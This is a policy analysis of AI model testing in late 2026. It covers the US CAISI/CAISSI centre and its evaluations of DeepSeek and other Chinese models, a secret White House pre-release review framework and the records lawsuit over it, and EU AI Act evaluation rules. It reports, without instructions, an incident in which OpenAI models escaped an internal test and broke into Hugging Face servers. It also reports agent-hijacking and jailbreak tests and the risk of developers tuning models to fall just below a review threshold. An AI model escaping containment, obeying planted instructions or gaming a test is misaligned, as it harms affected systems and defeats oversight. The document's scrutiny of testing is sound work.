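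By October 2026 the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. The office's job hardly changed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's primary point of contact, but for "commercial SI systems".

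The centre is both the industry's contact and its examiner, so it has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and Axios reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Some developers also switch off their filters for the centre's tests, as they do for the British institute's.

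The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. It replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Fall had resigned after three months. In November the head of NIST was still doing the director's job as well as his own.

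### The budget and the bill in Congress

For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and up to $10 million for work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The Associated Press puts the CAISI amount at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operating budget higher, at $15 million. It estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its AI Action Plan tasks on what IFP calls AI readiness.

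A bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

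Authorising money only gives Congress permission to spend it, and yearly spending bills provide the money. The early signs for 2027 were mixed. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI research among the work it supports at NIST and other science agencies. The House version cuts funding for NIST's research programmes to $725 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. In November 2026 the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

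OpenAI has also asked for the centre to get more money and support. It may simply want competent testers, but developers could also benefit if a stronger federal centre came with limits on state AI laws. Obernolte is working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a wider draft that would put the centre into law and override many state AI laws.

### How the centre compared DeepSeek with American models

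The centre's best-known publication is its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

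| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | American comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | V3.1 | Best US model tested | The US model solved over 20% more tasks |
| Cost of similar performance | V3.1 | GPT-5 mini | The US model cost 35% less on average |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 | US frontier models | DeepSeek was 12 times more likely to obey the attacker |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 | US reference models | DeepSeek answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% |
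| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models | US reference models | DeepSeek repeated four times as many |

In the hijacking test, a model worked as an agent on an ordinary task for a user, and CAISI planted malicious instructions to divert it. Hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. In the jailbreaking test, the user was the attacker. CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak and counted how often the model responded.

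The cost comparison measured the cost of reaching similar performance across 13 benchmarks. This is more useful to a buyer than the price per token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), because a model with a low price per token can still produce an expensive answer if it uses many tokens.

For the narrative test, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and counted answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. When it evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025, it reported a "CCP alignment score", which NIST defines as the percentage of the party's talking points on a question that the model agrees with, averaged across questions. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so the December scores are not comparable with the September ones.

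### Which choices were political

In its AI Action Plan, the White House asked for published evaluations of Chinese models, along with assessments of how widely people use foreign AI and where the US stands in international competition. That is why a report on security and performance also includes download counts, which are a weak measure of a model's quality.

Measurements can be accurate even if the target was chosen for political reasons, and there were good reasons to evaluate DeepSeek. Downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and a business that gives an agent access to its email needs to know how easily an outsider can take the agent over. But if a government publishes only its rivals' weaknesses, readers cannot tell how serious its own companies' weaknesses are.

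The narrative test was the most political part of the evaluation. It required judgments about what counts as a Chinese Communist Party narrative and which narratives are misleading, and CAISI belongs to a government in open competition with China. Its main findings don't include a matching score for how often models repeat the US government's claims. Users do have a particular reason to want to know about Chinese state influence, because the state dictates some of the political answers that models must give. But a fairer test would cover several governments and use an answer key written by outsiders.

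The result is also hard to interpret because NIST's summary does not give the underlying rates. "Four times as many" could mean 40 answers in 100 against 10, or 4 in 100 against 1. Either way, the American models must have repeated some of the narratives too. The jailbreaking result is clearer because NIST gives both percentages.

The choice of which models to compare is a technical matter, but it can decide the result of a cost comparison. NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", although the finding concerns only one American model, GPT-5 mini. This was a reasonable choice, since a buyer who wants that level of performance would probably consider it, but the result does not show that American models in general were cheaper.

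Lutnick went well beyond the results when he said the evaluation showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, so its results didn't cover other Chinese developers or other countries, such as France. His claim that "American AI dominates" was closer to the evidence, since the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. Putting both claims at the top of a NIST press release made a technical agency's work look like advertising. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

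Outsiders can check some of the results, because DeepSeek's weights are free to download and some of the benchmarks are public. They would need CAISI's help to repeat the private tests.

### What later evaluations suggest about bias

The centre's later reports often don't favour American models, which is evidence against political pressure having shaped the scoring. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) reported that DeepSeek's newest model was cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

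This time CAISI published its rule for choosing which American model to compare with DeepSeek V4. The rule excluded models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Even with a fair rule, which model is cheaper depends on the task. DeepSeek cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. If both models used the same number of tokens, a task with a million tokens of new input and 100,000 of output would cost $2.09 on DeepSeek and $1.20 on GPT-5.4 mini. A task with 100,000 tokens of new input and a million of output would cost $3.65 on DeepSeek and $4.58 on GPT-5.4 mini. On CAISI's actual tasks, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

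The same report estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing, to combine results from many benchmarks. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. On the scale CAISI published, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

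DeepSeek's own tests put its model only about two months behind. The gap between the two estimates comes largely from the choice of benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 60%. Contamination would produce that pattern, though PortBench may instead test skills that DeepSeek's model lacks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have looked at the scores and then picked the benchmarks that made DeepSeek look worst.

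CAISI also gave each of five subject areas equal weight, so the single abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. Weighting every benchmark equally would probably have shortened the eight-month gap, because DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but trailed it by 17 points in abstract reasoning. Neither weighting is obviously right, but CAISI published the one it used and the individual scores, so readers can try another.

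CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also contains results favourable to Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed the model. No publicly known hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, and it seemed harder to hijack than other models with downloadable weights. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai because scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. This is consistent with the British institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap.

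The safety comparisons in the GLM-5.2 assessment are less even, because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any added filters. The test is realistic for companies that host GLM-5.2 themselves, since they would run it without added filters by default. CAISI acknowledges that customers who use Z.ai's own service might get different results.

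Neither the DeepSeek V4 evaluation nor the GLM-5.2 assessment includes a score for Chinese government narratives, the part of the 2025 evaluation most open to political influence. The remaining methods look sound. The selection of models is a bigger problem than the scoring. Since June 2025, NIST's list of the centre's publications has included several evaluations of Chinese models and none devoted to an American one.

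### DualChem: a private benchmark on a subject the government chose

In October 2026 Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Experts assembled the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

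Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale then built the test, and its research lead worked alongside the centre's staff.

The two sides announced the partnership, a cooperative research and development agreement, in February 2025. Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and services to such an agreement but cannot pay its partner. Scale therefore presumably covered its own costs, while taxpayers paid for the centre's staff. Scale benefits because it sells testing to governments and companies. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about.

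The questions are private, but Scale evidently has them, since it has run about 30 models on the test. This is awkward for a government test because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. There is no sign that Meta has seen the questions, but the centre could reassure Meta's competitors by publishing who has access to them, as Epoch AI now does for FrontierMath.

The models got about half of the questions right, and the best model got about 67%. They often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

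Whether that is a failure depends on which experts rated the risks and benefits. A chemistry teacher might accept more risk than a counter-terrorism official, so a model trained to satisfy one would not satisfy the other. The government's choice of chemistry did not settle whose judgement to follow. To decide which models are too dangerous using DualChem, officials will need to know who the experts were and what standard they applied.

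### The pause in public reports

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came as officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was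 already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that implementing Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He accepted the need for the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

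The centre continued to publish. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and, on July 23, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The centre later reported on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and invited comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks. The Associated Press' statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. Either the pause never covered Chinese models or officials relaxed it for them.

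There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of what an unreleased model can do might help an attacker, especially before its developer has fixed the weaknesses. The case is much weaker for a summary score. The GLM-5.2 assessment reports that Mythos Preview, with its filters switched off, scored 57% on a test of writing software exploits, against 21% for GLM-5.2. If CAISI could safely publish that score in a report about a Chinese model, it is hard to see why it would have to withhold it from a report about Mythos.

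The pause also limits who can challenge the centre. When CAISI published its comparison with DeepSeek, readers could question the choice of rival and the missing percentages. They cannot question a result that is classified or that only the developer sees. The centre also plays a part in a testing framework that the White House finalised in August without publishing, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

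### Closer to the White House

*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

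In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials said the administration had asked people at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might change or tone down findings to please the industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Its statement instead mentioned Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

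Neither report includes evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The centre was not independent before, either. The Commerce Secretary could redirect its work without anyone's permission, and he had introduced the DeepSeek results with a boast about American dominance.

Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. Coordination is also a problem, because the NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department all have a part in testing. An elected president has a better claim than NIST's scientists to decide how much risk the country should accept.

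But that last point supports political control over decisions, not over measurements. A president can read that a model is good at hacking and still allow its release. If the officials who want a release also supervise the people measuring the danger, neither Congress nor the public can easily tell whether a reassuring result is accurate. An informal arrangement makes this worse because it may leave no record of who asked for what.

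Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish, and a fixed annual sum would help it keep staff. Neither would stop a White House official from holding back a report. To prevent that, Congress would have to require the centre to publish its results by a set date, except for details that would help an attacker. The centre would also have to be required to tell the committees that oversee it whenever someone outside the centre asks for a change.

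## The unpublished US framework for testing models before release

The executive order that led officials to pause the Commerce Department centre's public reports also created a new system for testing models before release, in which the NSA has the leading role. The order is public, but the framework that sets out how the system works is not, and the government is fighting in court to keep it secret.

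### What the order provides

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces alarm in Washington partly to April, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

The order gave the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up their classified hacking benchmarks, in consultation with NIST. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" if it is above a certain threshold, which the order does not define. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that was very good at helping people make biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

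The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could use it to find security flaws in its software before criminals have a similar tool.

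The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model, so crossing the threshold formally leads only to more testing and a staged release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets. Taxpayers therefore pay for the tests, and developers provide access to their unreleased models.

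Export controls give the government a less voluntary way to restrict a release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This led to a worldwide suspension of public access within 90 minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing over the framework. The department first let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on June 30.

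The framework did not exist yet, and the order does not link it to export controls. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer would surely remember what had happened to Anthropic. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already described the order as "voluntary in form" while noting how much machinery for government review it created.

### What the press has reported about the framework

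On August 3 the White House said the framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. An unnamed official told Axios that just because things were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

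The next day, several technology companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*, called the "current draft", so the framework may not have been final. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. The White House had declined to say who had agreed.

The framework reportedly began with closed models, which only their developers can run. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending it to open models.

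### The records request and the refusal

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. On August 7, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that had issued the June directive, but not to the NSA.

In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under the same order to help companies and agencies find and fix software flaws.

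Protect Democracy sued on September 1, complaining that the agencies had produced no documents. It argued that the records would be out of date by the end of an ordinary lawsuit because new models were going through the process every few weeks. In its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the nonprofit asked the court to make the agencies produce the records faster. It told the court that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or the threshold.

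The science office quickly released the first records, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted, as Marcus (2026) reported on September 15 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Marcus learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

On the same day, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request. It now wanted the framework's text, any GOLD EAGLE terms the government had given to AI companies, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The narrowed request omits the names of the participating developers, so Protect Democracy could win the case without the public officially learning which companies submit their models.

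On October 30 the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The office attached an index describing each record and its reason for withholding it, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents:

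| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security, and the office wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage". Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 protects some of the government's internal discussions, including communications with the president, deliberations before a decision and legal advice.

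Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. Two of them appear to conflict with what officials said in August. Exemption 1 applies only to information that the government has properly classified, but the official who spoke to Axios implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise.

The claim about deliberations has a similar problem. American courts generally don't let an agency use the privilege for deliberations to withhold a final policy it is applying, and the White House had announced that the framework was final. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover finished documents, so the government could lose the argument about deliberations and still keep the framework secret.

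The first message about trusted partners in the index is from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing organisations for early access before they had finished writing the rules.

### Which secrets protect the test

Hiding a test's questions and hiding the rules around it have different effects, according to Esposito and Zhang, whose formal model also underlies their case for public funding. They describe how a benchmark's validity, meaning how precisely its scores reflect a model's quality, changes from one period to the next:

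next validity = (1 − decay) × current validity + renewal

Decay is the share of validity that a test loses as models improve and its questions become familiar. Renewal is the validity that its owners add, for example by writing new questions. In the model, publishing the questions speeds up decay because developers can train on them. Publishing the procedures makes the owners more accountable, which increases renewal. Independence from the companies under test has the same effect.

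A hypothetical test starts with a validity of 100, loses 20% of it each year, and gains 20 points a year from new questions, so its validity stays at 100. If its owners publish the questions and the annual loss rises to 50%, validity falls to 70 after one year. If they publish only their procedures, and outside scrutiny raises the annual gain to 30 points, validity rises to 110 after one year.

Esposito and Zhang did not measure either effect. Their result follows from the assumptions that openness about procedures makes testers more accountable and that accountable testers maintain their tests better. Both assumptions are plausible, but a conscientious owner could also maintain a secret test well.

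Questions and procedures are also harder to separate than the model implies. Esposito and Zhang count a question as exposed if developers have tuned their models to the test's format or scoring rule. The scoring rule is part of the procedure, so publishing it could speed up decay too. For the NSA's test, the threshold is the difficult item to publish, because a developer that knew it exactly could train a model to score just below it and avoid the review.

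With that complication, the distinction helps to sort what the government is withholding:

| What is secret | Question or procedure | Would publishing it make the test easier to game? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Question | Yes, because developers could train models on them |
| Threshold for a covered model | Procedure | Probably, because developers could aim just below it |
| Steps of the review and terms for developers | Procedure | Very little, because participating developers know them already |
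| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Procedure | No |
| Names of developers and trusted partners | Procedure | No |
| Legal authority | Procedure | No |

Protecting the test justifies secrecy only for the items in the first two rows, and Protect Democracy has not asked for those. The companies that have seen the framework are the ones with the most to gain from gaming the test, so withholding it from everyone else does not make the scores more accurate.

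### The national security case

The government, however, argues mainly that disclosure could help enemies, and this is a serious concern. A leaked FrontierMath problem can harm only those being compared on it, whereas a realistic hacking task may contain an unfixed flaw or show how the NSA would break into a system. A hostile state could use even a general description of the test to work out which kinds of attack the agency had not thought of.

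Test results are sensitive for the same reason. If a foreign intelligence service knew which unreleased model had crossed the threshold, it would know which one to steal. If it had a list of trusted partners, it could target them too, since some may guard their access less carefully than the developer does. It could also see which hospitals and utilities were missing from the list and so had not been able to start repairing their software early.

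Developers need confidentiality too, because they show the government unfinished products and, according to the index, the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists. If officials published those lists, companies could stop volunteering, and the government would lose the early warning the system is meant to provide. The Congressional Research Service accepts that a review before release could help catch vulnerabilities and possible misuse sooner.

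Partial disclosure also carries risks. The date of an email and the name of one partner may each look harmless, but together they could identify a model and reveal when it was ready. Judges often lack the expertise to spot such combinations, which is one reason American courts usually give weight to the executive's predictions of harm. Officials also have some reason to avoid publicly committing to rules while models are changing so fast. The Daily Signal reported that defenders of the secrecy had cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing.

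These are good reasons to classify the questions and detailed results, and to keep partners' names secret until a model is released. The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is weaker, because officials could redact the threshold and anything else that would help an attacker. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

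The case does not cover the legal authority. The government claims only Exemption 5, which concerns privileged discussions, for the draft order that supposedly explains that authority, and does not claim a danger to national security.

### Favouritism and decisions that nobody can review

Early access to a powerful model is worth money because a security company that gets it weeks before its rivals can find flaws and sell the fixes first. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that competitors don't know what the trusted partners know, and that independent and open-source programmers seem to have no way of becoming partners.

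The nonprofit also fears that political donations could affect who gets favourable treatment. Its records request cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump has taken a close personal interest in how much companies give to his political causes. Neither the request nor the complaint offers evidence that a donation has influenced a decision about a model. But the secrecy would make such influence hard to detect, and it also leaves honest officials unable to show that their decisions were fair.

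The index contains one small clue about how partners are chosen. If they come from developers' customer lists, developers probably propose them and the government approves or rejects them. Officials would then have less room to reward a friend who wasn't already a customer, though they could still reject a company they disliked.

The voluntary design makes decisions hard to challenge. An applicant refused a government licence has a decision to appeal, but here a developer has agreed to cooperate, and the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A company left off the partner list may not even know that anyone considered it, and according to the complaint, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." A developer that expects to bring its next model to the same officials also has little reason to complain.

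Without the framework, Congress also has little information for deciding whether to replace the voluntary system with legal requirements. In a joint letter asking for the framework's release, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

The administration could reply that it needs no special law to ask companies for help. That is reasonable if companies can leave the programme whenever they like, but less convincing if refusing might lead to another export-control directive. Outsiders cannot judge how real that threat is without seeing the terms.

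Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy points out that these experts cannot tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. Outsiders could tell the NSA about such a gap, but only if they knew roughly what the agency tests for.

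### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two reforms that would leave the classified test in place. It objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error.

The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation admits that an extra step would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable.

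Such assessors could tell the NSA that a question was faulty or a threshold badly chosen. They would be independent of the developers, as Britain's AI Security Institute is, but not of the government, because the Defense Department pays them and the NSA is part of that department. They would therefore be less useful against political pressure.

The other reform would have NIST consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners that depend on an organisation's function. A rule might, for instance, admit any electricity company that serves more than a million people. Publishing the criteria would address much of the worry about favouritism without revealing who had access to which model. A company that met the rule but was turned away would know it had grounds for complaint, although it would also need an official with the power to hear the complaint.

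## The EU AI Act: benchmarks written into law

Britain and the United States test new models by agreement with developers. In the EU, the AI Act legally requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test those models itself. The Act is much less specific about which tests are good enough.

### Where the law relies on tests

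The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. These provisions matter most for benchmarks:

| Article | What it provides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The Commission encourages benchmarks for the accuracy and robustness of "high-risk" AI systems | Postponed with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the earliest |
| 51 and Annex XIII | Benchmarks help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk | In force |
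| 55 | Developers of those models must evaluate them | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| 68 and 90 | A scientific panel helps develop evaluation methods, including benchmarks, and can alert the AI Office to risky models | In force |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | In force and used |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | In force, no known use |
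| 93 and 101 | The Commission can demand changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer | In force, no known use |

Article 15 most directly encourages new benchmarks, but it sets no budget or deadline. It also covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, rather than general-purpose models as such. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules.

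Under Article 51, a model poses a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act provides for identifying these capabilities with technical tools, including benchmarks, but it does not list any benchmarks or pass marks. In practice, classification depends mostly on a cruder measure, the amount of computing used in training. The Act as adopted presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Computing is easy to count, and a developer cannot reduce the total by making its model do badly on a test.

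Benchmark results matter more when the amount of computing used to train a model is a misleading indicator of its risk. The Commission can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of businesses in the EU that use it. Article 52 also lets the developer of a larger model argue that it poses no systemic risk, and low benchmark scores would support that argument. A company could therefore want low scores when dealing with the Commission, even though high scores would help its advertising.

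Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the "state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Developers pay for this and choose most of the tests. They can show that they comply by following the EU's more detailed code of practice or in some other way. The AI Office can ask for a description of their evaluations and the results, but the Act does not require developers to publish either.

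Under Article 92, the Commission can later test a model itself if the documents provided do not settle whether the developer is obeying the rules, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests. If the results are worrying enough, the Commission can require safety measures or take the model off the EU market.

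The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million. Refusing a request for information is itself an offence that carries a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The first four months of enforcement

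The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

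The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. That is not surprising after four months, since the first step under the law is to request documents. But it means developers still don't know what the AI Office will accept as an adequate test, or how it will interpret a bad result.

The AI Office ran tests before it had the power to demand access. In July 2025, it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations of AI agents in an international exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

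The European Commission's AI Office has few people to enforce the Act. Stan (2026) reports a team of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission gave a slightly higher figure to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, telling him that more than 40 people worked in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Britain's AI Security Institute, which doesn't have to enforce a law, has had more than 100 technical researchers.

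Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, has complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao [高], 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The break-in happened shortly before those powers took effect, so it provides little evidence of how well they work.

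### Do existing benchmarks cover the risks?

A developer required to evaluate its model will probably start with the benchmarks it already runs. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well six benchmarks cover the subjects in the EU's code of practice. The code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack) and nine propensities (things a model tends to do, such as make up facts).

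The researchers looked at which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported using. They chose five of these, including the bias test BBQ and MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the companies' documents mentioned, to see whether a newer test would do better. The six benchmarks supplied 194,955 questions.

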